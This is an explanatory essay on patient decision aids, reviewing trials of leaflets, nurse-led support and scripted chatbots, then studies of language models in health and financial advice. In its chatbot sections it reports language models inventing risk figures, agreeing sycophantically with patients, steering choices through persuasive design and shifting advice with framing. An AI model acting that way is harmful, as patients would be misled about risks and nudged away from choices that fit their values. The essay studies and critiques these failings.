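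According to Henrard, the 2024 edition again found that aids led fewer people to choose elective surgery and prostate screening. It also found that they led more people to choose bowel-cancer screening. Effects on other decisions were mixed or absent. The overview of cancer-screening reviews reports effects in the same direction for prostate and bowel-cancer screening, and a fall in breast-cancer screening.

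These effects are probably modest. The ratio for surgery was 0.79 in the 2014 edition and moved closer to 1 in 2017. Between 2017 and 2024, the estimated gain in knowledge also fell, from 13.3 points to 11.9, and the ratio for informed choices that matched people's values fell from 2.06 to 1.75. For prostate screening, the separate review of 19 trials described earlier found no statistically significant effect on whether men were tested.

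Cheng and colleagues looked at surgery in more detail. Across the 42 trials that recorded patients' choices, the ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.04, so on average aids had little or no effect. The results for particular operations were more varied:

| Operation | Trials | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower spine surgery | 2 | 0.70 | 0.49 to 1.01 |
| Permanent heart pump | 2 | 0.77 | 0.51 to 1.15 |
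| Prostate cancer surgery | 3 | 0.91 | 0.65 to 1.26 |
| Caesarean section | 4 | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.14 |
| Hip or knee replacement | 6 | 1.01 | 0.89 to 1.15 |
| Preventive removal of breasts, ovaries or womb | 5 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.24 |

The interval excludes a ratio of 1 only for preventive surgery, which people chose more often after using an aid. The estimate for spine surgery is in the opposite direction, but the differences between operations could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Cheng and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on surgical choices as very low.

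Still, there is good reason to expect decision aids to make some patients more likely to choose a test or treatment and others less likely, because patients' misunderstandings don't all favour the same option. Henrard notes that patients tend to overestimate the benefits of medical treatment and underestimate the harms. A man who believed that prostate screening saved many lives may lose interest when he learns how few it saves. But a diabetic patient who feared a new medicine may learn that its side effects are rarer than she thought.

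Whether an aid leads more or fewer people to take a test can also depend on what the comparison group received. If that group received nothing, the aid may work partly by reminding people that the test exists. The Australian trial described earlier compared an aid with the government's booklet, and the aid lowered the number of people who took the bowel-cancer test, the opposite of the pooled result.

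### How an unchanged total can hide changed choices

Suppose that 50 out of 100 patients with bad knees choose a replacement under usual care. If they understood the options, 20 of those 50 would prefer exercise and painkillers, and 20 of the 50 who declined would prefer the operation. The other 60 have already chosen what suits them. Three different aids could then have these effects:

| Effect of the aid | Patients who have surgery | Ratio | Patients whose choice suits them |
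|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual care) | 50 | 1.00 | 60 |
| Corrects all 40 unsuitable choices | 50 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Corrects only the 20 who had unwanted surgery | 30 | 0.60 | 80 |
| Frightens off 20 people whom surgery suited | 30 | 0.60 | 40 |

The best of these aids changes 40 choices but leaves the number of operations the same. The worst reduces surgery by exactly as much as an aid that helps, so counting only operations in a trial would not distinguish the two.

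A trial also can't show directly which patients changed their minds, because each patient either gets the aid or does not, and researchers can compare only the totals for the two groups. The ratio of 1.01 for hip and knee replacement may mean that aids changed nobody's choice, or that similar numbers of people switched to surgery and away from it.

### What should count as success

There are some good arguments for judging decision aids by whether they change choices. Choices are easier to measure than patients' values because hospital records show who had an operation. If an aid changes no one's choice, it is also hard to justify its cost by better scores on knowledge tests. And when one option is clearly better for everyone, as with what Wennberg calls effective care, more people choosing it is an improvement.

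There is no correct rate of surgery when the decision depends on the patient's preferences. If one decision aid helps women with a high inherited risk of cancer understand that risk and they choose more preventive operations, while another leads patients with back pain to choose fewer operations, both aids may be working. A better standard for these decisions is whether the choice fits the patient's values, if researchers can measure that.

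Thirteen trials in the Cochrane review used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice. Like the method in the Dutch bowel-screening study, it counts a choice as informed only if the person passes a knowledge test and acts in line with their attitude to the option.

An aid can therefore raise the score without changing anyone's choice. Suppose that 60 in 100 people act in line with their attitudes, with or without an aid. If half of those 60 pass the knowledge test under usual care, 30 in 100 people make an informed choice. If four-fifths of them pass with an aid, 48 in 100 do. These figures are almost the same as the review's 295 and 481 in 1,000, although nobody in the example chose differently.

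The example shows that the review's result is weaker evidence of changed choices than it looks, though it does not prove that knowledge explains the whole result. Including knowledge in the measure still makes sense, because a patient's choice can match an attitude that rests on a mistake. For example, she may take the stroke tablet because she thinks it prevents 25 strokes in every 100 people. Researchers could address both concerns by reporting knowledge and the fit between attitude and choice separately as well as together.

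### Why the measures are contested

The score also depends on where researchers set the pass mark. *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation* (Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a study with 13 knowledge questions. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 8 correct answers to 13, the share of people classed as having made an informed choice fell from 88% to 19%. Some researchers set the pass mark at the median score, so about half the participants count as knowledgeable even if they all know little.

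Testing what patients know also requires deciding which facts matter. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused trouble, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Some people consider this the main harm of screening, while others think mentioning it would only frighten patients. A knowledge test that gives every question one point treats overdiagnosis as no more important than any other fact. Experts can also disagree about the right answer, because estimates of how many lives breast screening saves vary widely.

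Ghanouni and colleagues compare informed choice to justice. Most people want trials to be just, but few would score each verdict as just or unjust by testing how much of the evidence the jury remembered. They suggest that researchers publish the results for each question, avoid pass marks where they can, and treat informed choice as several outcomes instead of one.

Asking about a person's attitude to a test is also a rough way to measure their values. A man who has already decided to be screened will probably say he favours screening, so his answer may reflect his choice rather than his reasons for it. Attitudes can also come from the decision aid itself, and values exercises have the same problem.

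The main alternative is to predict choices from patients' ratings of their goals. A different weakness here is that the statistical model learns which choices fit which goals from the choices patients made. If 90 in 100 patients took the stroke tablet because their doctor told them to, the model could predict that everyone would take it and be right for 90 of them, even though their values played no part.

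Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews of measures of informed choice and found no consensus on what informed choice is or how to measure it. One of the reviews, covering only cancer screening, counted 131 measures. Patients also differ in what they want to know. In one surgical trial that Sprosen and colleagues cite, 88% wanted to hear how the operation would affect their activities in the short term, but only 62% wanted the technical details.

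Only 21 of the 209 trials, about one in ten, contributed to the Cochrane result on fit. Sepucha and colleagues found that 13 of 86 earlier trials, about one in seven, had reported it. Cochrane's summary for general readers, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, gives the small number of contributing trials as the reason for only moderate confidence in the finding. Henrard adds that the Cochrane reviewers suspected publication bias. If researchers tended to leave out the measure when it showed no improvement, the true effect would be smaller than the published one.

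### Aids against good standard care

An aid adds less when patients already get good information. Jansen, Henskens and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*, tested this at a large Dutch hospital. They randomly assigned 134 women who expected to have a breast removed either to standard care or to standard care plus an online aid. The aid took 15 to 20 minutes, compared the types and timing of reconstruction, and included exercises on values. Everyone assigned to the aid completed it in the week before first seeing the plastic surgeon.

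Standard care was already thorough. A cancer surgeon or nurse gave women leaflets on the options. A plastic surgeon then explained the choices with photographs and drawings, in a first consultation that averaged 43 minutes, and referred the women to a website. After they had decided, decisional conflict averaged 17 out of 100 with the aid and 20 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores below 25 are associated with readiness to act on a decision.

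Nine of 61 women with the aid chose no reconstruction, compared with 15 of 59 without it, but the pattern of choices did not differ significantly between the groups. A year after surgery, regret averaged 16 out of 100 in both groups.

The trial is stronger evidence about how women felt than about how well they chose. The researchers did not test knowledge separately or measure whether the operations matched the women's values. They had designed the trial to detect an eight-point difference in decisional conflict, assuming that women without the aid would score about 34. The actual scores left much less room for improvement, though the confidence interval still just included an eight-point benefit. One of the plastic surgeons had helped write the aid, which may have improved what that surgeon told women in both groups.

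Other trials of breast reconstruction fit the same explanation. Jansen and colleagues cite one in which women without an aid scored 36 on decisional conflict a month after joining the trial, and the aid lowered scores by about 8 points. Two others compared an aid with improved standard care, such as an official leaflet given to every woman. Neither aid reduced decisional conflict, though knowledge improved.

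*Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect at a hospital in Xi'an, China. The 98 patients had pulmonary nodules, small spots on a lung scan that are usually harmless but can be cancer. The options are repeat scans, a biopsy or surgery. All the patients spoke to a doctor for about ten minutes. Patients in one group then spent about 20 minutes with a trained nurse, who took them through a printed aid and asked what mattered to them. The others got only practical instructions for the option they had chosen.

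Decisional conflict averaged 22.9 in the group that had the nurse and the aid, and 48.0 in the other group. Patients in the first group also got about three more answers right on a seven-question quiz. Over the next six months, 73.3% of them completed at least one recommended diagnostic procedure, compared with 48.9% of the other group.

This trial does not show what the aid would have done on its own, because the group that received it also got 20 minutes with a nurse. Patients knew which group they were in and rated their decisional conflict straight after the session. The researchers had written the quiz to cover the options described in the aid, which gave patients who had read it an advantage.

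The rise in completed procedures is the more interesting result because it reflects what people did. Yuan and colleagues interpret it as better adherence, meaning that more patients carried out their plans. That would clearly benefit someone who meant to have a repeat scan but would otherwise have missed it. But the session could also have pressured reluctant patients into having tests. The trial cannot rule this out because it did not check whether the procedures matched what each patient had said was important.

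The contrast between the Dutch and Chinese trials suggests that aids help most where consultations are short and patients get little other support. But the trials also differed in the disease, the country and the nurse's role, any of which could explain the contrast. A better test would randomly assign patients in the same clinic to a short consultation, a long one, or a short one with an aid, and measure their knowledge, their choices and how well those choices fit their values.

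### Adherence, health and cost

There is only weak evidence that decision aids make people more likely to stick with their choices, as might be expected if aids help people choose what suits them. Of the 25 trials in the 2024 review that examined adherence, five found an improvement and 20 found no significant effect. Small trials can easily miss a real effect, so these results do not rule one out. Poor adherence is also not always a failure, because a patient who stops taking the stroke tablet after getting muscle pain may be following her values more closely than one who continues.

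There is no good evidence that decision aids improve health. According to Henrard, no trial in the 2024 review measured their effect on clinical outcomes. The 2017 edition found no apparent difference in anxiety or general health between people with aids and people without them. Cheng and colleagues also found no effect on quality of life, depression or anxiety among people considering surgery. These results offer some reassurance that aids don't cause harm, and they count against aids only if the aim was to improve health.

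The effect on costs is also uncertain. In the 2017 edition, two trials found lower costs with an aid and four found similar costs. Fewer operations could save money, but more bowel screening or diabetes medicine would raise spending, at least at first. The Cochrane reviewers still list adherence, costs and the use of health services as subjects for further research.

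## Whether chatbots can do the explaining

The nurse in Xi'an could answer a patient's question or ask one in return, which a printed aid cannot do. But few hospitals can spare a nurse for 20 minutes per patient. A chatbot built on a large language model, a program that produces text from patterns learned in huge collections of writing, could do some of that work at any hour and at little cost. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

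### What a language model adds and what it puts at risk

A leaflet on the stroke tablet can answer only the questions its writers thought of. A patient may want to know whether the muscle pain would go away if she stopped taking the tablet, or whether "3 in 100" still holds for an 80-year-old. A chatbot can respond to those questions, put the figures into simpler words or another language, and ask her how she would feel about each outcome. It could take her through swing weighting in ordinary conversation and point out where two of her answers conflict.

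A fixed decision aid shows every reader the same text, while a language model writes each answer anew, which also creates risks. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, warn that a model may answer differently when someone repeats or rephrases a question. It can also get facts wrong, leave things out or reassure people falsely.

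Invented figures are especially dangerous in a tool that explains risks. Researchers check a good risk calculator against what happened to real patients, but a language model asked "What is my risk?" can reply "about 6 in 100" just as fluently without any such check. Koliou and colleagues therefore want models to explain estimates from a validated calculator, without changing the number or the time period, and never to produce their own.

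Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. One patient might write "I don't really need this tablet, do I?" and another "I'm terrified of having a stroke." If the chatbot agrees with both, each will keep their original opinion and think the chatbot has confirmed it.

Steering is harder to spot in a conversation than on a page. Koliou and colleagues warn against systems that guess patients' values from their demographic data, hide value judgements in the order of the options, or use persuasive design to favour surgery. The expert scores for drug plans in California also contained value judgements, but researchers could study the single formula that produced the scores.

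Reviewers can read a whole leaflet before patients see it, but they cannot read every answer a chatbot might give. If 1 in 100 answers contained an invented figure, reviewers who checked 300 answers would still have a 5% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding none would therefore not let them confidently rule out a thousand such answers in 100,000. They would also have to repeat the check after important software updates, because these can change the answers.

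One precaution is to make the model work only from an approved leaflet, but even rewording can make an explanation worse. Koliou and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 simplified surgical consent forms from 15 medical centres, lowering their median reading level from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model also made the text more readable, but reviewers rated its descriptions of the risks lower than the originals. None of the consent-document studies that Koliou and colleagues reviewed showed that patients understood more or decided better.

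### Chatbots that follow a script

Some of the longest-running research on patient chatbots concerns inherited cancer risk. The chatbots in this research avoid most of these problems because people wrote their answers in advance. AYA-RISE, from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, is a chatbot and online portal for adolescents and young adults with a cancer risk syndrome. According to BiotechHunter's *Intervention For AYAS With Cancer Risk Syndromes*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, "real people" created the chatbot's text.

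In a pilot study, 20% of the young people correctly reported their lifetime risk of cancer before a clinic visit, and 90% did so after the visit and a chat with the chatbot. The share who knew their risk of cancer by age 30 rose from 40% to 60%. Their distress did not change significantly. The clinic visit could have produced most of these gains in knowledge.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Intervention For AYAS With Cancer Risk Syndromes (AYA-RISE)* describes a randomised trial that has enrolled 115 people and aims to improve both risk communication and decision-making. A randomised trial can separate the two, since a young person could learn the right percentage from the chatbot without finding it any easier to decide about screening.

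The BRIDGE trial tested a scripted chatbot on a much larger scale. According to ecancer's *Can chatbots help with genetic testing for cancer risk*, an algorithm identified people in Utah and New York whose family histories suggested an inherited risk of cancer. The researchers then divided more than 3,000 of them into two groups. They offered one group the usual two appointments with a genetic counsellor, one before the test and one after. For the other group, a chatbot replaced the first appointment.

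The trial's report, *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models*, concludes that the findings support wider use of chatbots. But uptake measures access, not whether the people who went ahead understood the test or whether those who declined had good reasons. Many people also abandon such tools. The report cites a review of six studies in which an estimated 37% of people completed a chatbot's assessment of their genetic cancer risk (confidence interval 15% to 66%).

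Committees can audit a scripted chatbot much as they audit a leaflet. But a scripted chatbot cannot handle questions its writers did not foresee, and handling those questions is the main reason for wanting a language model. Good results from AYA-RISE or BRIDGE would therefore provide little evidence about whether a model that writes its own answers is safe.

### A model-based aid for arthritis

Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, tested an aid that uses OpenAI's o3 language model. Juvenile idiopathic arthritis is a long-term inflammation of the joints that begins before the age of 16. Several drugs can treat it, and guidelines often don't firmly recommend one. The aid combines a questionnaire about the patient's preferences with the medical record, and suggests up to two drug plans. The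 developers restricted it to a library of guidelines, drug information and clinical studies to make fabricated answers less likely.

Three specialists from two countries each reviewed ten real cases with the names removed. They wrote down the treatment they would recommend, then rated the aid's answer as unacceptable, acceptable or excellent on four measures:

| Measure | Ratings of acceptable or excellent | How often any two specialists agreed on whether an answer was acceptable |
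|---|---|---|
| Safety | 97% | 93% |
| Taking account of the patient's preferences | 97% | 93% |
| Suitable treatment | 70% | 60% |
| Factual consistency | 60% | 33% |

The aid recommended the same combination of drug types as each specialist in only one case out of ten. But the specialists matched one another in at most one case, so a mismatch with them cannot show that the aid was wrong.

The ratings for factual consistency are more worrying, although the specialists disagreed about those too. In three cases the aid recommended methotrexate, a standard arthritis drug, because the patient had done well on it before. The specialists pointed out that those patients had taken it with a stronger drug. Patients are least likely to catch this sort of mistake, because the answer is plausible and draws on real facts from the record.

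The high score for preferences is weaker evidence than it looks, because another language model invented the preferences in the ten cases. Barbaric and colleagues also demonstrated the aid to 34 patients, 27 of them aged 12 to 18, but none of them used it to make a decision. Two-thirds thought it would make choosing a medicine easier, but about half answered "maybe" when asked if it would help them choose one. Several liked the questionnaire because it made them think about what to tell their doctor.

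### A diabetes display and the limits of small studies

*Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) describes a study of a display rather than a chatbot, but the participants kept wanting to ask it questions. The display showed a person's predicted risk of type 2 diabetes beside the population average, with a chart of the factors behind the prediction. Users could change the age, weight and smoking status and see how the predicted risk changed. The 15 participants, mostly with scientific or technical backgrounds, imagined that a sample patient's data were their own.

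The main analysis covered ten participants. One asked whether the percentage referred to the next ten years or to a lifetime. The IPDAS standards warn against leaving out the time period. Others lost confidence when they lowered the body weight and the predicted risk rose. The display held cholesterol and other measurements fixed while the weight changed, which may have created combinations unlike those of the patients in the model's training data. A chatbot beside the chart could explain this if its designers had given it a description of how the model worked. Without one, it might make up a plausible medical reason.

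Ngai and colleagues report that people understood the display better than they thought. For the risk estimates, six of the nine people with complete scores were rated higher by the researchers than by themselves. But the two scores may not be comparable, because participants rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, while the researchers scored what participants said in interviews. Even if the scores were comparable, six out of nine is compatible with a true share of people who underrate their understanding anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

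Studies of this size are good at finding problems but poor at showing that a tool is safe. If a missing time period confuses one user in five, a study of ten people has an 89% chance of including at least one such user (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and one clear complaint is enough to justify fixing the problem. But if the arthritis aid made a dangerous recommendation in one case out of 20, a test of ten cases would have a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰). Neither study had a comparison group, so neither could show whether the tool improves decisions.

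### When users and models work together

A much larger trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, first reported in 2025, did have a comparison group. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

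When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%, which was no better than the comparison group.

The conversations suggest why. People left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. In one pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

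All three models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. The arthritis aid used a later kind that works through a problem before answering. But knowing more medicine would not close most of this gap, since the old models scored 95% on naming conditions when they had all the facts. To close it, newer models would have to ask people for the missing facts and then make the conclusion hard to overlook. They may well do this better, but only another trial with real users could measure it, because a model's exam score predicted little about how its users did.

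Bean's scenarios also had right answers. A conversation about the stroke tablet would be harder to score, because it would have to leave the patient with correct figures and a choice that fits what she cares about. Quan and Chin's experiment on gist and verbatim summaries came closer to this, but they had also fixed the right answer beforehand.

### Advice that sounds expert

People who cannot check a piece of advice may judge it by its style. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote three versions of a piece of personal finance advice, all with the same facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the expert version was structured around principles, and the peer version was informal and drew on personal experience, like a post in an online forum.

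Each of 285 American adults rated the advice in four situations. They rated the expert style more favorably than the AI style on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. They thought the expert style was clearer, less likely to mislead and less likely to cause financial harm, although both styles gave the same recommendation for the same reasons. They found the peer style the most readable but thought its source was less knowledgeable than the AI.

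Labels mattered less than style. Participants who saw no label still preferred the expert style on eight ratings. Correct labels changed little, but false ones had more effect. When the AI-style advice carried a human label, people rated its overall quality 0.42 standard deviations higher than when it had no label.

A chatbot can write in any of these styles, so companies have an obvious commercial reason to make it sound like a financial planner. This would help users if they were rejecting good advice because it sounded mechanical, but it would also make them more likely to accept bad advice. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger, because Kapadia and colleagues did not vary the quality of the advice, and participants said what they would do without risking any money.

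Patients also react to who they think is speaking. Koliou and colleagues cite a British experiment in which 88% of people thought consent to surgery was valid after an explanation by an AI system, but only 60% were satisfied with the exchange. When the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon, more than 93% were satisfied.

### Does wording sway the adviser too?

A good leaflet states a risk both ways, for example that 4 in 100 people will have a stroke and 96 will not. Someone who asks a chatbot about a risk will usually state it only one way. If that wording changes the chatbot's advice, the chatbot will pass on the framing effect that the leaflet was meant to reduce.

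*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording the same odds changes a chatbot's advice, using seven models and 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. A question might mention a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of not getting it, and the model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Switching between the two wordings changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%.

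Reversals from "yes" to "no" were rare, at 0.6%. The most common change was from uncertainty when a model read about the chance of success to "no" when it read about the chance of failure. A patient could still be advised to refuse the treatment instead of having a conversation about the options.

In Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, the models chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, much as people did in Tversky and Kahneman's problem about 600 lives. They could first read up to four of seven cards with details such as costs and side effects. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the certain option when the text described gains rather than losses:

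| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

More information usually reduced the effect, but for GPT-4o-mini the gap was slightly larger with four cards than with no cards. The reductions may also overstate how much the cards lowered the models' sensitivity to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they could push a model towards the certain option without making it any less sensitive.

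The six models in that experiment all answered without reasoning first. Models that reason before answering seem more consistent. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost the same way whether the text described gains or losses and whichever option came first. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 changed their choices a great deal and were more sensitive to framing than the people were.

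Ge and colleagues also compared how models handle described and experienced risks. They gave each model the same choices with stated probabilities and with a list of 20 or 100 past results. Conversational models often chose differently when they had the list, while reasoning models changed only moderately. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the list and the stated probabilities do not give quite the same information. In the paper's example, an option with a 70% chance of $100 pays out 15 times in 20, which is 75%.

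Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as a steady reasoning model in Ge's experiment, yet its advice changed in 33% of cases in Zhang's, probably because the tasks differ. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated prizes, and the result is the same in either wording. "Should I take this job?" has no answer that can be calculated this way, so the wording can affect the advice more. Most decisions that people bring to a chatbot are more like the job question.

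A model that chooses consistently may also still give poor advice. Ge and colleagues measured rationality by how closely a model's choices followed the highest average payoff. An adviser that always recommended the option with the highest average payoff would ignore a cautious buyer's good reasons for choosing insurance plan B.

Framing effects are fairly easy to reduce. When Zhang and colleagues converted the probabilities into a standard form, the share of cases in which the wording changed the advice fell from 34% to 7%. A designer could have the chatbot restate every risk both ways before it answers, and show the restatement to the user, since the same wording may have influenced them too.

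### Warnings about the chatbot itself

Most chatbots carry a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes". Users can't tell from it which answers to doubt, much as the Oregon students couldn't tell from the warning about memorable deaths how far off their estimates were. Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller warnings work better.

Researchers randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only a generic disclaimer. The other four read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Two of these groups read about the risks in general, and two read about the risks for health questions. In each pair, one group's cards also explained how the models work and why this leads to errors. Everyone then went through the same five prepared conversations with a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

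The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, the typical person who read the cards trusted chatbots less than about two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer did. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, although the researchers had hoped they would.

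The cards affected users differently. Without them, people who understood language models less well trusted the models more and felt surer about when to rely on them. The cards reduced trust most among these people but did not change their confidence. People who knew more about AI became more confident with the cards than similar people who had seen only the disclaimer, while people who dislike analytical thinking became less confident. The researchers measured knowledge of AI with two questions, so they could sort people only roughly.

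The effects also varied with the task. For medical questions and help with an impairment, the cards changed how people compared chatbots with ordinary web searches, but people preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship whether or not they had the cards.

Zhou and colleagues treat the lower trust as a correction, and it probably was for people who trusted chatbots most and understood them least. The lack of any gain in confidence is harder to judge, because people who overestimate their ability to spot bad answers should become less confident when they learn how convincing those answers can be. Greater confidence would be a good sign only if people's judgement also improved, and the experiment did not test whether they relied on the right answers.

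A better test would give people a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose that, without a warning, they accept 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the incorrect ones. If a warning lowered these figures to 65% and 45%, it would have made people more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. If it lowered them to 78% and 30%, people would have become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A warning with that effect would probably have to be more specific than a general notice, for example by telling users to check any percentage that comes without a time period or a named source.
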